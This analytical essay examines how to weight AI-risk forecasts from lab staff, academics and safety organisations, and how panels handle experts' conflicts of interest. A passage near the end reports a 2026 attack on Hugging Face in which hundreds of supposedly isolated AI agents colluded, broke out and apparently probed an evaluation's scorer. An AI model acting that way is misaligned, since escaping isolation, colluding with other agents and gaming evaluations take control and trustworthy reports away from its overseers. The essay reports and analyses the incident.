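How much harm such biases do depends partly on the audience. In *Are Investors Naive About Incentives?*, Malmendier and Shanthikumar (2007) examined trades on the New York Stock Exchange. Large traders, mostly institutions, didn't buy more than usual after a "buy" recommendation, and they sold after a "hold", which officially means keeping the shares. They discounted positive recommendations more when the analyst had ties to the underwriter. Small traders bought after a "buy" and did nothing after a "hold", whether or not the analyst had such ties, and they lost money as a result.

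The institutions discounted the recommendations but did not ignore them. The published version, *Are small investors naive about incentives?*, reports that large traders still bought after a "strong buy". Discounting was sensible because analysts nearly always lean towards optimism, and years of prices had shown by how much. A reader who used the same method for AI risk would have neither advantage. The method would be safer for forecasts of AI capabilities, where outcomes are known within months and the reader can learn whose estimates tend to be too high.

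### Could discounting silence the people who know most?

Discounting might also change what insiders do. An engineer who publicly criticises her employer risks her job. If readers discount her warning because she works there, she may decide it would have too little effect to justify the risk, and keep quiet. People who worry about AI might turn down jobs at labs to protect their credibility, leaving fewer employees who would object to a dangerous release.

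Both effects are plausible, but no published study appears to have measured either, and the nearest evidence is mixed. The doctoral student who feared being thought a crackpot shows that people hold back when they expect to be dismissed, though the student feared being dismissed for an opinion, not an employer. In the disclosure experiments, a minority of advisers toned down their advice because they expected listeners to discount it. But lab employees signed *Pacing the Frontier* even after critics had spent years dismissing lab warnings as marketing, though the employees had their managers' support.

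Evan Hubinger and Neel Nanda both joined AI labs, but the choices of two well-known researchers don't show how many others stayed away. Pay, access to models and moral objections to the work would also affect whether someone joins a lab, and for most people they probably matter more than how a survey will weight their answers.

A stronger worry may be that if readers trust former employees and ignore current ones, an employee with concerns has a reason to resign before speaking. Once she leaves, she gains credibility but stops seeing new models and incidents, so her knowledge soon goes out of date.

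The harm also depends on how readers discount. Excluding lab staff discards their warnings along with their reassurances. A reader who believes that lab staff understate the danger, and adjusts their estimates upwards, gives their warnings more weight. Readers can also discount an insider's unsupported probability estimate while giving full weight to test results that others can check, which would give the insider a reason to push for those results to be published.

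Researchers could test fairly inexpensively whether discounting lab employees' estimates makes them less likely to share them. They could invite lab employees to an anonymous survey, tell a random half that the published average will give their answers less weight, and compare the two halves' response rates. LEAP already gets few replies from lab staff, so even a small further drop would matter.

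## How much does a discount change a combined estimate?

Discounting lab estimates might make lab staff less willing to give them, so an aggregator should know how much the discount would change the combined estimate. It can raise the combined estimate by a third or leave it unchanged, depending on which other groups the aggregator doubts.

### The weighting formula

A simple model treats each expert's answer, in log-odds, as the truth plus two errors:

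answer = T + g + e

T is the true risk. The shared group error, g, is the same for everyone in a group. The individual error, e, is specific to one person, who may have misread a paper or answered in a gloomy mood. Nobody knows g or e for any particular answer, so the aggregator has to assume how large each tends to be. The standard deviations of g and e are t and s, so their variances are t² and s².

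Suppose a group has n members. In the group's average, individual errors partly cancel out and their variance falls to s²/n. The shared error doesn't cancel, so its variance stays at t². The average therefore has a total error variance of t² + s²/n. If different groups' errors are unrelated, the most accurate combination gives each group's average this weight:

weight = 1 / (t² + s²/n)

The aggregator multiplies each group's average by its weight, adds the results and divides by the sum of the weights.

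Suppose the true risk is 10%. If t is 1, the average of a very large group will fall between 4% and 23% about two-thirds of the time. If t is 2, the range is 1.5% to 45%.

The formula also shows why a second hundred people from one employer add almost nothing. With t at 1 and s at 1.5, one employee's answer gets a weight of 0.31. The average of ten employees' answers gets 0.82, the average of a hundred gets 0.978, and the average of two hundred gets 0.989. The weight can never exceed 1, however many employees answer. Four people from four employers with unrelated errors would have a combined weight of 1.23.

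### Combining 225 experts

Suppose a survey reaches 100 lab staff who average 4%, 100 academics who average 10%, and 25 safety staff who average 25%. These averages are −3.18, −2.20 and −1.10 in log-odds, and s is 1.5 in each group. The aggregator can combine them in several ways:

| Assumption | Labs' share of the weight | Universities' share | Safety organisations' share | Combined estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
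| Every person counts equally | 44% | 44% | 11% | 7.5% |
| t = 1 for every group | 34% | 34% | 32% | 10.2% |
| t = 2 for labs only | 12% | 46% | 43% | 13.7% |
| t = 2 for safety organisations only | 44% | 44% | 11% | 7.5% |
| t = 2 for both | 17% | 66% | 17% | 10.2% |
| Labs excluded | 0% | 52% | 48% | 15.9% |
| Safety organisations excluded | 50% | 50% | 0% | 6.4% |

Weighting every respondent equally gives 7.5%, the same as discounting the safety staff's estimates. The survey reached only a quarter as many safety staff as members of each other group, so an aggregator who weights respondents equally discounts the safety staff without meaning to. If the survey had reached 25 lab staff and 100 safety staff instead, the same method would have given 14%.

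Discounting only the labs raises the estimate from 10.2% to 13.7%. Discounting the safety organisations equally brings it back to 10.2%. The two discounts roughly cancel because the labs' 4% and the safety organisations' 25% are about equally far from the academics' 10% in log-odds.

The combined estimate would move if the academics were closer to one side. If they had averaged 5%, discounting both labs and safety organisations would have lowered the combined estimate from 8.1% (with t at 1 for every group) to 6.4%. A symmetrical discount moves the estimate towards whichever group the aggregator still trusts, so the aggregator needs good reasons for trusting that group.

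All of these figures are also less precise than they look. Even if the model is right and t is 1 for every group, the 95% range around 10.2% runs from 3% to 26%, so the change from 10.2% to 13.7% is small compared with the uncertainty.

The groups may also share errors. Murphy and colleagues acknowledge that giving all of LEAP's panellists the same background information makes their forecasts less independent. If all three groups of the 225 experts also shared an error with a standard deviation of 1, the range would run from 1% to 52%. No choice of weights could narrow that range, because every group's average would contain the same error.

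### Shifting as well as down-weighting

Suppose the aggregator also believes that working at a lab halves the odds people give. To correct for this, she doubles the lab staff's odds, which raises their average from 4% to 7.7%. With t at 1 for every group, the combined estimate rises from 10.2% to 12.5%. If lab staff exaggerate the risk and she should have halved their odds, the correct combined estimate is 8.2%.

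If she makes the upward shift and also sets t to 2 for labs, she gets 14.7%. This may count the same suspected bias twice. The shift already corrects for the bias she suspects, so t should cover only her remaining uncertainty. If she raised t only because of that bias, she should lower it after making the shift.

If she thinks labs are equally likely to halve the odds or double them, the two possible corrections average to zero, so she shouldn't shift their estimate. But the extra uncertainty adds 0.48 (the square of 0.69) to the variance of the labs' group error. This reduces their weight by about a third, and the combined estimate becomes 11.3%.

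### Why the answers can't reveal the error

The survey gives three averages, but the aggregator has to estimate four unknowns, the true risk and the shared error of each group. Many combinations of these would produce the same survey answers. If the labs are right, academics have overstated the odds by a factor of 2.7 and safety staff by a factor of eight. If the safety staff are right, academics have understated the odds by a factor of three and labs by a factor of eight.

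We can estimate s from the differences between answers within each group, and roughly estimate t from the differences between the groups' averages. In this example, the standard deviation of the three averages is 1.04, which suggests a t of about 1. But with only three groups, the 95% range for t runs from about 0.5 to more than 6. The calculation also assumes that t is the same for every group, so it can't show whether labs deserve less trust than universities. It also can't rule out selection as the cause of the gap.

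Academics and company researchers gave similar answers in Field's survey, which could mean that both groups are roughly right or that both learned the same mistake.

### Evidence from outside the survey

Short-range questions that have already resolved are the most obvious substitute. If lab staff and academics forecast the same hundred outcomes and the lab staff's probabilities are consistently too high, an aggregator can measure the lab staff's shared error directly. *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (2025) simulates a related problem, in which an AI model learns to forecast from either prediction market prices or actual outcomes. In the simulation, market prices varied little but included the experts' shared error, while outcomes had much more random variation but less bias. The larger the shared error was, the fewer outcomes the model needed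 before learning from them worked better than learning from market prices.

A shared error may change after someone measures it. *Experts' earning forecasts* compares stock analysts' predictions of company profits with the profits later reported. American analysts were far too optimistic in the early 1990s, nearly unbiased from 1993 to 1995, and too optimistic again during the internet bubble. The bias in their forecasts three months ahead became small after 2003. Bias also differed between industries. An aggregator who measured the bias in 1992 and corrected for it in 1994 would have made the forecasts worse. Measurements of AI experts' shared errors might go out of date just as quickly.

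Changes in people's estimates after they join or leave an employer could help determine how large a correction should be. If people's estimated odds typically fell by 40% when they joined a lab and recovered when they left, a correction of about that size would be reasonable. It would address only the error caused by the job, because any error people already had when they were hired would not show up as a change. LEAP has started to collect some of the necessary data. In spring 2026, it repeated a question from its first wave about AI's impact on society by 2040, according to the Forecasting Research Institute.

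For now, an aggregator can only state her assumptions and show how much they matter. For the 225 experts, she might publish 10.2% as the main estimate and add that it ranges from 7.5% to 13.7% if t is 2 for one of the two suspect groups. A reader who thinks t should be 3 for labs can redo the calculation. The range reflects only the effect of the discount and is narrower than the uncertainty about the risk itself.

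### Weighting people by their performance

The mathematician Roger Cooke developed a method that weights each expert by how well she answers test questions, regardless of her employer. Engineers and risk analysts have used it for decades on subjects such as nuclear safety and volcanoes. The test questions, called seed questions, concern the expert's own field and have answers that the analyst knows, or soon will, but the expert doesn't.

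For each question, the expert gives three values. She thinks there is a 5% chance that the answer is below the first, a 50% chance that it is below the second and a 95% chance that it is below the third. If she judges her own uncertainty well, about 90% of the answers should fall between her outer values, half of them on each side of the middle value. Her calibration score is roughly the probability that someone who judged their uncertainty perfectly would, by chance, match this pattern at least as badly as she did. Her information score is higher if her ranges are narrow. Her weight is the product of the two scores, or zero if her calibration score is below a cutoff.

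Experts' calibration scores can differ by a factor of thousands. Suppose two experts answer 20 seed questions, and each expert's hits and misses are split evenly between high and low. The first expert's ranges contain 16 of the answers, which gives her a calibration score of about 0.62. The second expert's ranges contain ten, which gives him a score of about 0.0001. He would get almost no weight even if his ranges were several times narrower than hers.

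This method treats a lab employee fairly, because she loses weight only if her own answers are poor. But seed questions about AI would mostly concern progress and adoption, and forecasting those well may be weak evidence of skill at judging catastrophe. The method also doesn't correct for errors that a group shares. If all 100 lab staff did well on the seed questions, they could together receive most of the weight, even if they had all made the same mistake about extinction. An aggregator could avoid this by using performance weights within each group and the group formula between groups, but she would again have to choose t.

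### Separating bias, information and noise

Satopää and colleagues published a model in 2021 that would help an aggregator choose between shifting an estimate and reducing its weight. The model divides forecasting error into bias, information and noise. As *Collected Notes on Aldrich-Mckelevey Scaling* (2023) summarises it, bias is the average difference between forecasts and the truth, and information is the covariance between the two, meaning how far they rise and fall together. Noise is variation in the forecasts that is unrelated to the outcome.

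If lab staff's estimates are biased, the aggregator can shift them to compensate. If the estimates are noisy, she can survey more staff, because averaging reduces noise. If staff lack information, neither remedy helps much, and she should give their estimates less weight. *Partial Information Framework* (2015) recommends removing any bias before combining the forecasts.

Two groups can be equally accurate for different reasons. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026) applied the model to language models trained to forecast under different reward systems. One version improved mainly through better information, while a comparatively large part of another's improvement came from reduced noise. The same analysis could show whether lab staff and academics differ in bias or in information, but only for events whose outcomes are already known.

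### Publishing each group's answer

An aggregator can also report the groups separately, giving each group's median, interquartile range and size, and let readers choose their own weights. The Forecasting Research Institute did this in its 2023 project with concerned experts and sceptics, whose estimates of the chance of existential catastrophe were about 20 percentage points apart. Pooling their estimates would have produced a middle figure that few of them believed.

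Keeping the groups separate also let the institute study what might reduce their disagreement. It looked for questions that would be settled by 2030 and change participants' minds the most. The answer to one of the best questions would be expected to narrow the 20-point gap between the groups by only about one point. But the groups gave fairly similar medians, 30% and 40%, for severe harm from AI over the next thousand years, so they disagreed more about how soon and how AI would cause harm than about whether it is dangerous.

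Separate medians alone don't serve the many readers who need one number. An official given three medians will probably combine them in her head, with weights that nobody can inspect. Separate medians are most useful alongside a combined estimate, so that readers can see what produced it.

### What aggregators do now

LEAP adjusts for affiliation to make its sample representative, not to discount the estimates of some employers' staff. Murphy and colleagues give computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists a quarter of the weight each, which is close to what the formula gives if every group has the same t. They also reweight by age, gender, education, experience, continent, ties to Effective Altruism and employment at a top lab, defined as one of the ten companies behind the 20 models trained with the most computing power. In the first wave, the weighting doubled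 lab staff's share to 16% and cut the share of people with ties to Effective Altruism to 12%.

Across the first three waves, the reweighting typically left the experts' median forecasts unchanged, and the largest change was 0.38 standard deviations. A change that large would not be trivial for a risk estimate. If experts' answers had a standard deviation of 1.5 in log-odds, it would be enough to move the estimate from 10% to 16%.

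Murphy and colleagues describe LEAP as free from the financial incentives that may distort industry leaders' public statements. This is too generous, since a quarter of the weight goes to people who work in the industry. LEAP does offer prizes for accuracy, which give panellists a reason to be honest about questions that will soon have answers.

AI Impacts recruits broadly and then checks whether particular groups are responsible for the result. In 2023 it invited about 20,000 authors from six leading AI venues, without mentioning risk in the invitation, and 15% took part. AI Impacts' *FAQ* reports that industry and academic respondents each gave a median of at least 5% for extinction or similarly severe disempowerment. People who had thought little about the social effects of superhuman AI also gave 5%, so enthusiasts for the subject can't alone have produced that median. These are good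 checks against a lopsided sample, but they can't detect an error that all the groups share.

The next survey, from December 2024, was published in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, the median doubled to 10% and the mean was 18.3%. The safety leaders' median of 25% in February 2026 therefore implies odds three times as high as the researchers', down from more than six times when compared with the 2023 survey.

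AI Impacts analysed 1,580 responses to the 2024 survey and thinks they probably include too few researchers from frontier companies, because those companies now publish less at the venues it uses to find participants. In effect, the survey unintentionally gives lab staff less weight. Reweighting the responses could help only if enough lab researchers had answered, and it would still assume that those who publish think like those who don't.

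Metaculus, a public forecasting platform, has long combined forecasts using a median that gives recent ones more weight and ignores the forecaster's employer. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, says, without giving figures, that the site is popular with Effective Altruists and readers of LessWrong, a forum where many people expect human-level AI soon. If that is right, a thousand Metaculus forecasts could share the same error, and their number would make the median look more reliable than it is.

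### Who chooses the weights?

The person who chooses the discounts can usually get the answer she wants. With the 225 experts, excluding the labs for their financial interest gives 15.9%. Excluding the safety organisations on the grounds that their funding depends on alarm, and halving the labs' odds on the grounds that executives use fear as advertising, gives 4.6%. Each step has a respectable argument behind it, and a reader who sees only the final figure and its justification can't tell whether the aggregator tried other methods first.

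Aggregators should therefore fix the weights before they see the estimates. A written plan would list the groups, the value of t for each, and any shift and the reason for it. It would also need rules for unclear cases, such as a professor who is also a vice-president at Meta, or an engineer who left a lab last month but kept her shares. Aggregators would publish the plan before the survey opens and report the undiscounted estimate next to the discounted one.

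Choosing discounts in advance protects against bias less than planning the analysis of a drug trial does, because everyone already knows roughly what each group of experts will say. An aggregator who decides to discount estimates from safety organisations can predict that this will lower her combined estimate. She can test herself by imagining that the lab staff had said 25% and the safety staff 4%. If she would no longer want the same discounts, she chose them for their effect on the answer.

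She could also let people who disagree set the weights. Suppose a sceptic of AI risk sets t to 2 for safety organisations and gets 7.5%, while someone more worried sets it to 2 for labs and gets 13.7%. Averaging their results in log-odds gives 10.2%, the same as trusting all three groups equally. They might have reached that figure without any discount, but with this procedure readers can at least see how much of the disagreement is about whom to trust.

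## What rules do governments, advisory panels and funders apply?

Few public bodies set numerical weights for experts. They choose who may join a panel, what members must declare and who may vote, and these choices discount some experts' views without anyone writing down a number. The main rules in late 2026 differ a good deal:

| Body | Limits on who takes part | What people disclose | Who decides |
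|---|---|---|---|
| EU scientific panel | No current employees or contractors of AI providers | Five years of interests, current shares and family interests, all published | Members vote, but the Commission can bar a member from a vote |
| UN scientific panel | No UN staff; at most two people of one nationality or affiliation | Financial, professional and personal interests, declared to the UN | The 40 members, with recusal where agreed |
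| International AI Safety Report | The chair selects the writers; governments nominate advisers | Writers' affiliations, printed in the report | The chair and writers; advisers only comment |
| US federal advisory committees | Nobody excluded by employer, but membership must be balanced | Experts file confidential financial reports | Members, except where their own finances bar them |

None of these bodies adjusts an estimate because of who gave it. The EU excludes company staff, the UN limits how many people can come from one employer, and American committees mostly exclude people from particular decisions.

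### The EU's scientific panel

The European Union has the strictest rule on company staff. *Article 68* of its AI Act sets up a panel to advise the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces the Act's rules on general-purpose models. Members must be independent of any provider, a term that includes anyone who develops an AI system and puts it on the market, even free of charge. During their two-year terms, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) bars members from working for a provider or having a contract with one that could affect their independence.

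The Commission's initial draft of October 2024 required experts to have no conflict of interest at all, according to LexisNexis' *EU AI Act secondary legislation* (2025), but the final version requires only independence from providers. Under the draft, an academic with a grant from a safety foundation might have been ineligible, like an engineer at Google.

Such an academic can now join, but she has to declare the grant. Applicants use the form attached to the European Commission's *Call for expression of interest for the establishment of a scientific panel* (2025) to declare jobs, consultancy, unpaid posts and research support from the previous five years, whether with companies, non-profits or governmental bodies. They also declare current shareholdings above €10,000, relevant family interests, and any position in which they defended an opinion on the subject. Officials decide case by case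 whether to reject an applicant with a declared interest, appoint her without restrictions, or keep her out of certain discussions, drafting and votes.

The EU therefore treats research grants from companies and safety foundations alike, but it lets employees of safety organisations serve on the panel and excludes employees of AI labs. The European Commission's *AI scientific panel* lists 60 members, most of them academics. They also include Marius Hobbhahn and Adam Gleave, who lead the safety organisations Apollo Research and FAR.AI, and Miles Brundage, who left OpenAI in 2024. The exclusion applies to current employment, so former lab employees can still bring some inside knowledge to the panel.

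The panel's membership matters because the panel votes on whether to send the AI Office a formal alert that a model may pose a serious risk across the EU. An alert needs a simple majority of members, or 31 of the 60. If company staff held 12 seats and always voted against alerts, 31 of the other 48 members (65%) would have to vote in favour. If people from safety organisations held those 12 seats and always voted in favour, only 19 of the other 48 (40%) would have to join them. The EU rule prevents a bloc of company staff but not one of people from safety organisations. Nobody has shown that either group would vote this way.

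The difference is reasonable because the panel helps enforce a law against AI companies, and a lab employee could end up judging her employer or its main competitor. A safety organisation that doesn't provide AI systems isn't usually a target of its enforcement. This reason is much weaker for a panel that only estimates risk, because people at safety organisations may also have something to gain from a high estimate.

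Some critics think the rule lets in too much company influence. *The hazard of industry influence on the independent scientific panel*, from the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, argues that AI providers have spent years building up think tanks and capturing academia. The council thinks this makes it impossible for the Commission to manage conflicts of interest on the panel. It also warns that companies could overturn decisions in court if the panel isn't impartial. The legal risk is a good reason for caution, but banning everyone whose university or institute had taken company money would exclude many of the people able to assess a frontier model.

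The EU has other ways to get information from companies. The panel can hold hearings with them, and a third of its members can ask the AI Office to demand documents from a provider. Companies also sit on a separate Advisory Forum of 174 experts and organisations. Its members include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral, according to Lupa.cz's *Česko bude mít hlas v poradním orgánu Unie k AI Actu*. This arrangement resembles the cancer agency's practice of letting specialists with conflicts of interest inform a decision without making it.

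It is too early to know how well the arrangement works. The European Commission announced the appointments in June 2026, in *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support*. According to the Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, the panel held a special meeting on loss-of-control incidents on 9 October and first met in person on 23 November.

### The UN's scientific panel

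The UN General Assembly created a 40-member panel in August 2025 to summarise research on AI's opportunities, risks and impacts. The Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities* (2025) bars UN employees from the panel but not employees of AI companies. The UN's *Panel Members* lists Joëlle Barral, who leads AI research at Google DeepMind; Maximilian Nickel, a research director at Meta; and staff of Microsoft and Salesforce.

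No more than two of the panel's 40 members may share an affiliation or a nationality. The affiliation limit is a rough form of down-weighting, because no single employer can have more than 5% of the seats, however many good candidates it has. This is sensible if colleagues tend to share errors. But it doesn't limit an industry's total share, since 20 companies could in principle have two seats each.

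Candidates must disclose financial, professional and personal interests when nominated, and members must keep this information up to date. As written, the rule treats money from a safety foundation like money from a company. According to *One Expert, Many Seats* (Kahl, 2026), the UN assessed the declarations before nominating anyone and agreed on measures such as recusal where necessary.

The UN Scientific Panel on AI has disclosed less to the public than an EU panel would. Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) complain in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* that the panel's first report included no declarations of members' interests. It named the panel's funders (Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund) without giving amounts or conditions. They argue that readers can't check whether anyone has captured the panel, but they don't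 claim that anyone has. In September 2026, Ahmed reported in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel's Ties* that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed the AI companies it was assessing.

Tucker and colleagues also object that the report presents a broad consensus, with only a note that no member endorses every point. Readers would want to know if the company researchers disagreed with the professors, but they can't tell from a single agreed text. Tucker and colleagues add that the panel warns against relying on developers' tests of their own systems, yet uses a good deal of evidence from developers. Even a panel without company staff would face that problem.

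Governments have interests too. Tucker and colleagues note that states approve the climate panel's summaries line by line, and ask whether states could filter the AI panel's findings the same way. According to the UN's FAQ, the AI panel's findings are not subject to UN review or approval. CFR's *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* identifies a different weakness: the resolution didn't specify how the panel would set its rules of procedure. For the UN's climate and biodiversity panels, an assembly of member states sets those rules, including the conflict-of-interest policy.

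The United States complained about the "nontransparent way" the UN had chosen the panel's members, according to the Inquirer. Ukraine raised a possible conflict of interest involving an expert nominated by Russia, according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*. A national government can put pressure on an expert much as an employer can, so it makes sense for the same clause to cap how many members share a nationality or an affiliation.

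The panel's first thematic brief assessed the July 2026 attack in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The UN's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) summarises the brief's conclusion that stopping the attack did not guarantee that people can reliably control AI agents. Panel members from Google DeepMind and Meta were assessing a competitor's failure. A harsh verdict might hurt OpenAI, but it might also bring new rules for their own employers, so a reader can't easily tell which way their company ties would have pushed them.

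### One scientist, three bodies

Governments commissioned the International AI Safety Report after the 2023 AI summit at Bletchley Park. According to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026), 29 countries, the UN, the EU and the OECD each nominated an adviser, but the independent experts had full discretion over the content. *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025), an update to the previous edition, specifies that the advisers gave only technical feedback. The report has no voting panel, and its 2026 acknowledgements list reviewers from industry and civil society, so companies and campaigners can both comment on the text without controlling it.

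The discounting therefore depends mainly on the chair, Yoshua Bengio, who chose the writers. He is an eminent computer scientist who also founded LawZero, an AI safety non-profit. Kahl reports that Britain, which ran the project, gave a £720,000 contract without competition to Mila, the research institute Bengio founded, to employ staff for the report. Officials assessed conflicts of interest first, as the law required, but a minister told the House of Lords that they had to confirm only that the assessment existed.

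Bengio also advises the Alignment Project, a British research programme with £27 million from government, industry and philanthropy. The programme awarded LawZero up to £697,756 for a project he leads. Ministers said that the programme's advisory board has no role in choosing grants, which is an important safeguard, but they did not answer a question about what interests the advisers had declared. Kahl does not accuse Bengio of wrongdoing, but he fairly points out that each institution can follow its own rules without checking how an expert's other roles affect the job it has given him.

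Declaration forms would not solve a second problem, which is that the three bodies share members. Bengio co-chairs the UN panel and sits on the EU panel, and Maksym Andriushchenko, one of the report's writers, is also on the EU panel. If all three bodies reach the same conclusion, a policymaker might count three independent confirmations, even though some of the same people contributed to each. The bodies could reduce this double counting by publishing how their memberships overlap.

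### American advisory committees

In the United States, the Federal Advisory Committee Act requires advisory committees to be fairly balanced in their members' points of view, but it doesn't exclude anyone for working at an AI company. The president's council of advisers on science and technology, which David Sacks co-chairs, includes Mark Zuckerberg, Jensen Huang and Marc Andreessen, who all have a large financial interest in AI policy.

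What a member may vote on depends partly on how she was appointed. Some members represent an industry or another group. They are openly there to promote that group's interests, so the criminal law on conflicts of interest doesn't apply to them. Others sit as independent experts and count as temporary government employees. That law applies to them, as it does to the FDA's advisers, and it covers their employer's financial interests as well as their own.

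Federal ethics regulations usually allow an expert on an advisory committee to help decide on rules for the whole industry she works in, provided the rules don't affect her employer differently from other companies. A lab employee could therefore advise on safety tests for every frontier model, but not on a contract for her own lab.

That exception covers her job but not her shares. If she owns more than a small amount of stock, she may need a waiver like those the FDA grants. People who aren't committee members can get waivers too. In 2025 the White House granted them to Sacks, then its adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, who had kept some technology investments.

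The law also applies to employees of safety organisations, but it will seldom affect them. A licensing rule for AI models could directly change a lab's profits, whereas its effect on a charity's donations is hard to predict. The law therefore restricts company staff more, even though it doesn't mention companies.

### Funders with a stake in a lab

Coefficient Giving, known as Open Philanthropy until November 2025, is one of the largest funders of AI safety work and has longstanding ties to AI labs.

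In 2017 Open Philanthropy granted OpenAI $30 million over three years, and Holden Karnofsky, the foundation's co-founder, joined OpenAI's board. In its published account of the grant, the foundation disclosed that two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, were its technical advisers and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. The Amodeis later co-founded Anthropic, where Karnofsky now works. Dustin Moskovitz, the foundation's main donor, was an early investor in Anthropic and has reportedly moved much of his stake into a non-profit vehicle.

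Critics argue that such ties bias grants. A foundation whose donors own Anthropic shares, or whose staff have friends there, may prefer research that helps labs build AI more safely over campaigns to stop them building it. Researchers who want grants may then avoid criticising Anthropic. The bias could affect survey results without directly changing anyone's risk estimate, by determining which researchers stay in the field.

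A pledge to give the money away weakens the charge of greed but doesn't remove the conflict of interest. Anthropic's co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. Suppose one of them owns $1 billion of shares and a new law would halve their price. She would lose $100 million herself, and the causes she supports would lose $400 million. Concern for those causes could bias her against the law even if she had no selfish motive.

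Funders can also point to grants for critics of the labs. For example, a fund associated with Jaan Tallinn, another early investor in Anthropic, gave money to Daniel Kokotajlo's AI Futures Project. That is decent evidence against crude capture, but outsiders don't know which applications the fund rejected. A better test would give the same applications, with the names removed, to some advisers who own lab shares and some who don't. If the two groups ranked them similarly, that would suggest the shares matter less than critics fear.

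A stricter funder could exclude shareholders from decisions about work that might affect their company. This rule would be easy to apply to a grant for studying one lab's products but harder to apply to AI policy research. Nearly all of that research could affect Anthropic, so the funder might lose many of its most knowledgeable advisers.

### Who paid for FrontierMath?

Funding can also affect the tests that experts use to judge AI progress. In November 2024, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the technology, released the FrontierMath benchmark, which OpenAI had paid for. Epoch acknowledged the funding in an update to its paper around 20 December, when OpenAI announced that its new o3 model had scored about 25% on the benchmark, far more than earlier models. The funding became widely known only in January 2025, after someone wrote about it on LessWrong.

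The dispute was about access as well as money. OpenAI could see most of the problems and solutions, and some of the mathematicians who wrote them hadn't known OpenAI was involved. Epoch said its contract had prevented it from disclosing the partnership earlier, and that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train models on the problems. Epoch also admitted that it should have insisted on the right to tell the contributors.

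Epoch then published an account of what OpenAI owned and could see, and arranged to withhold the solutions to 50 problems. If a model did much better on the other problems, that would be a reason to suspect that it had had access to their solutions. In April 2025, Epoch tested the public version of o3 itself and reported a score of about 10%, which readers could compare with OpenAI's figure. The result didn't prove that OpenAI had cheated, because the public model differed from the one OpenAI had tested in December and may have used less computing power.

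The episode resembles a sponsored drug trial more than a biased forecast. The funding could matter even if nobody at Epoch favoured OpenAI. A forecaster with no ties to any company could still have overestimated AI progress by taking the 25% figure at face value, and adjusting for her affiliation wouldn't have corrected the error.

Undisclosed industry ties are common in neighbouring research. In *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (2026), Joseph Bak-Coleman and colleagues examined studies of social media in leading journals. About half had authors with disclosable industry ties, such as earlier funding, jobs or collaborations, and most of those ties did not appear in the published papers. Some of the largest social media companies, including Meta and Google, are also AI labs. The finding suggests that discounting only the researchers who declare an interest would penalise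 the honest ones and miss many who have undisclosed ties.

### Inside access without an inside job

Someone who combines risk estimates but excludes those from lab employees still needs to know what those employees have seen. One solution is to give access to a lab's models and records to outsiders whose salaries the lab doesn't pay.

METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack shows how much such access can reveal. In August 2026 the non-profit reported that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. METR thought the agents were mainly trying to find out how the evaluation's scorer worked. An outsider could hardly have worked this out from the damage at Hugging Face alone. The UN panel's job is to summarise existing research, so its assessments depend on somebody having this kind of access.

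METR has long said that it doesn't accept payment from labs for its evaluations, although it has used free model access and computing credits. Refusing payment removes one reason to please the labs, but METR still needs to stay on good terms with them. An evaluator may soften its criticism of a company that could later refuse it access, much as the underwriters' analysts had reason to praise companies whose business their banks wanted.

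Outside evaluators may also need a company's permission to publish. When METR evaluated GPT-5 in 2025, it disclosed in its report that OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve the report. Companies have good reasons to check for trade secrets and security risks, but readers can't tell whether a reviewer removed details for those reasons or to avoid embarrassment.

In September 2026, Dario Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* called for a closer arrangement, with third-party evaluators embedded inside the labs. Anthropic committed to accepting them, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would too. An embedded evaluator could see training plans and incidents as they happened, instead of testing a finished model for a few weeks. That would help with the questions on which lab staff have their clearest advantage.

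How far readers should trust such evaluators depends on the terms of their contracts:

| Term | Weak version | Stronger version |
|---|---|---|
| Who pays | The lab being evaluated | A government, or a common fund that no single lab controls |
| Who controls access | The lab can withdraw it at any time | The evaluator has a fixed term and guaranteed access |
| Who may publish | The lab approves the whole report | The lab can remove only secrets and security risks, within a deadline |

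The two companies made these pledges voluntarily, so they could withdraw them unless a contract or law prevented it. Even under the stronger terms, an evaluator who spends years inside one lab may become friends with its staff, adopt their assumptions or hope for a job there. Moving evaluators between labs every year or so would reduce that risk, but each would spend the first few months learning how the new company works.
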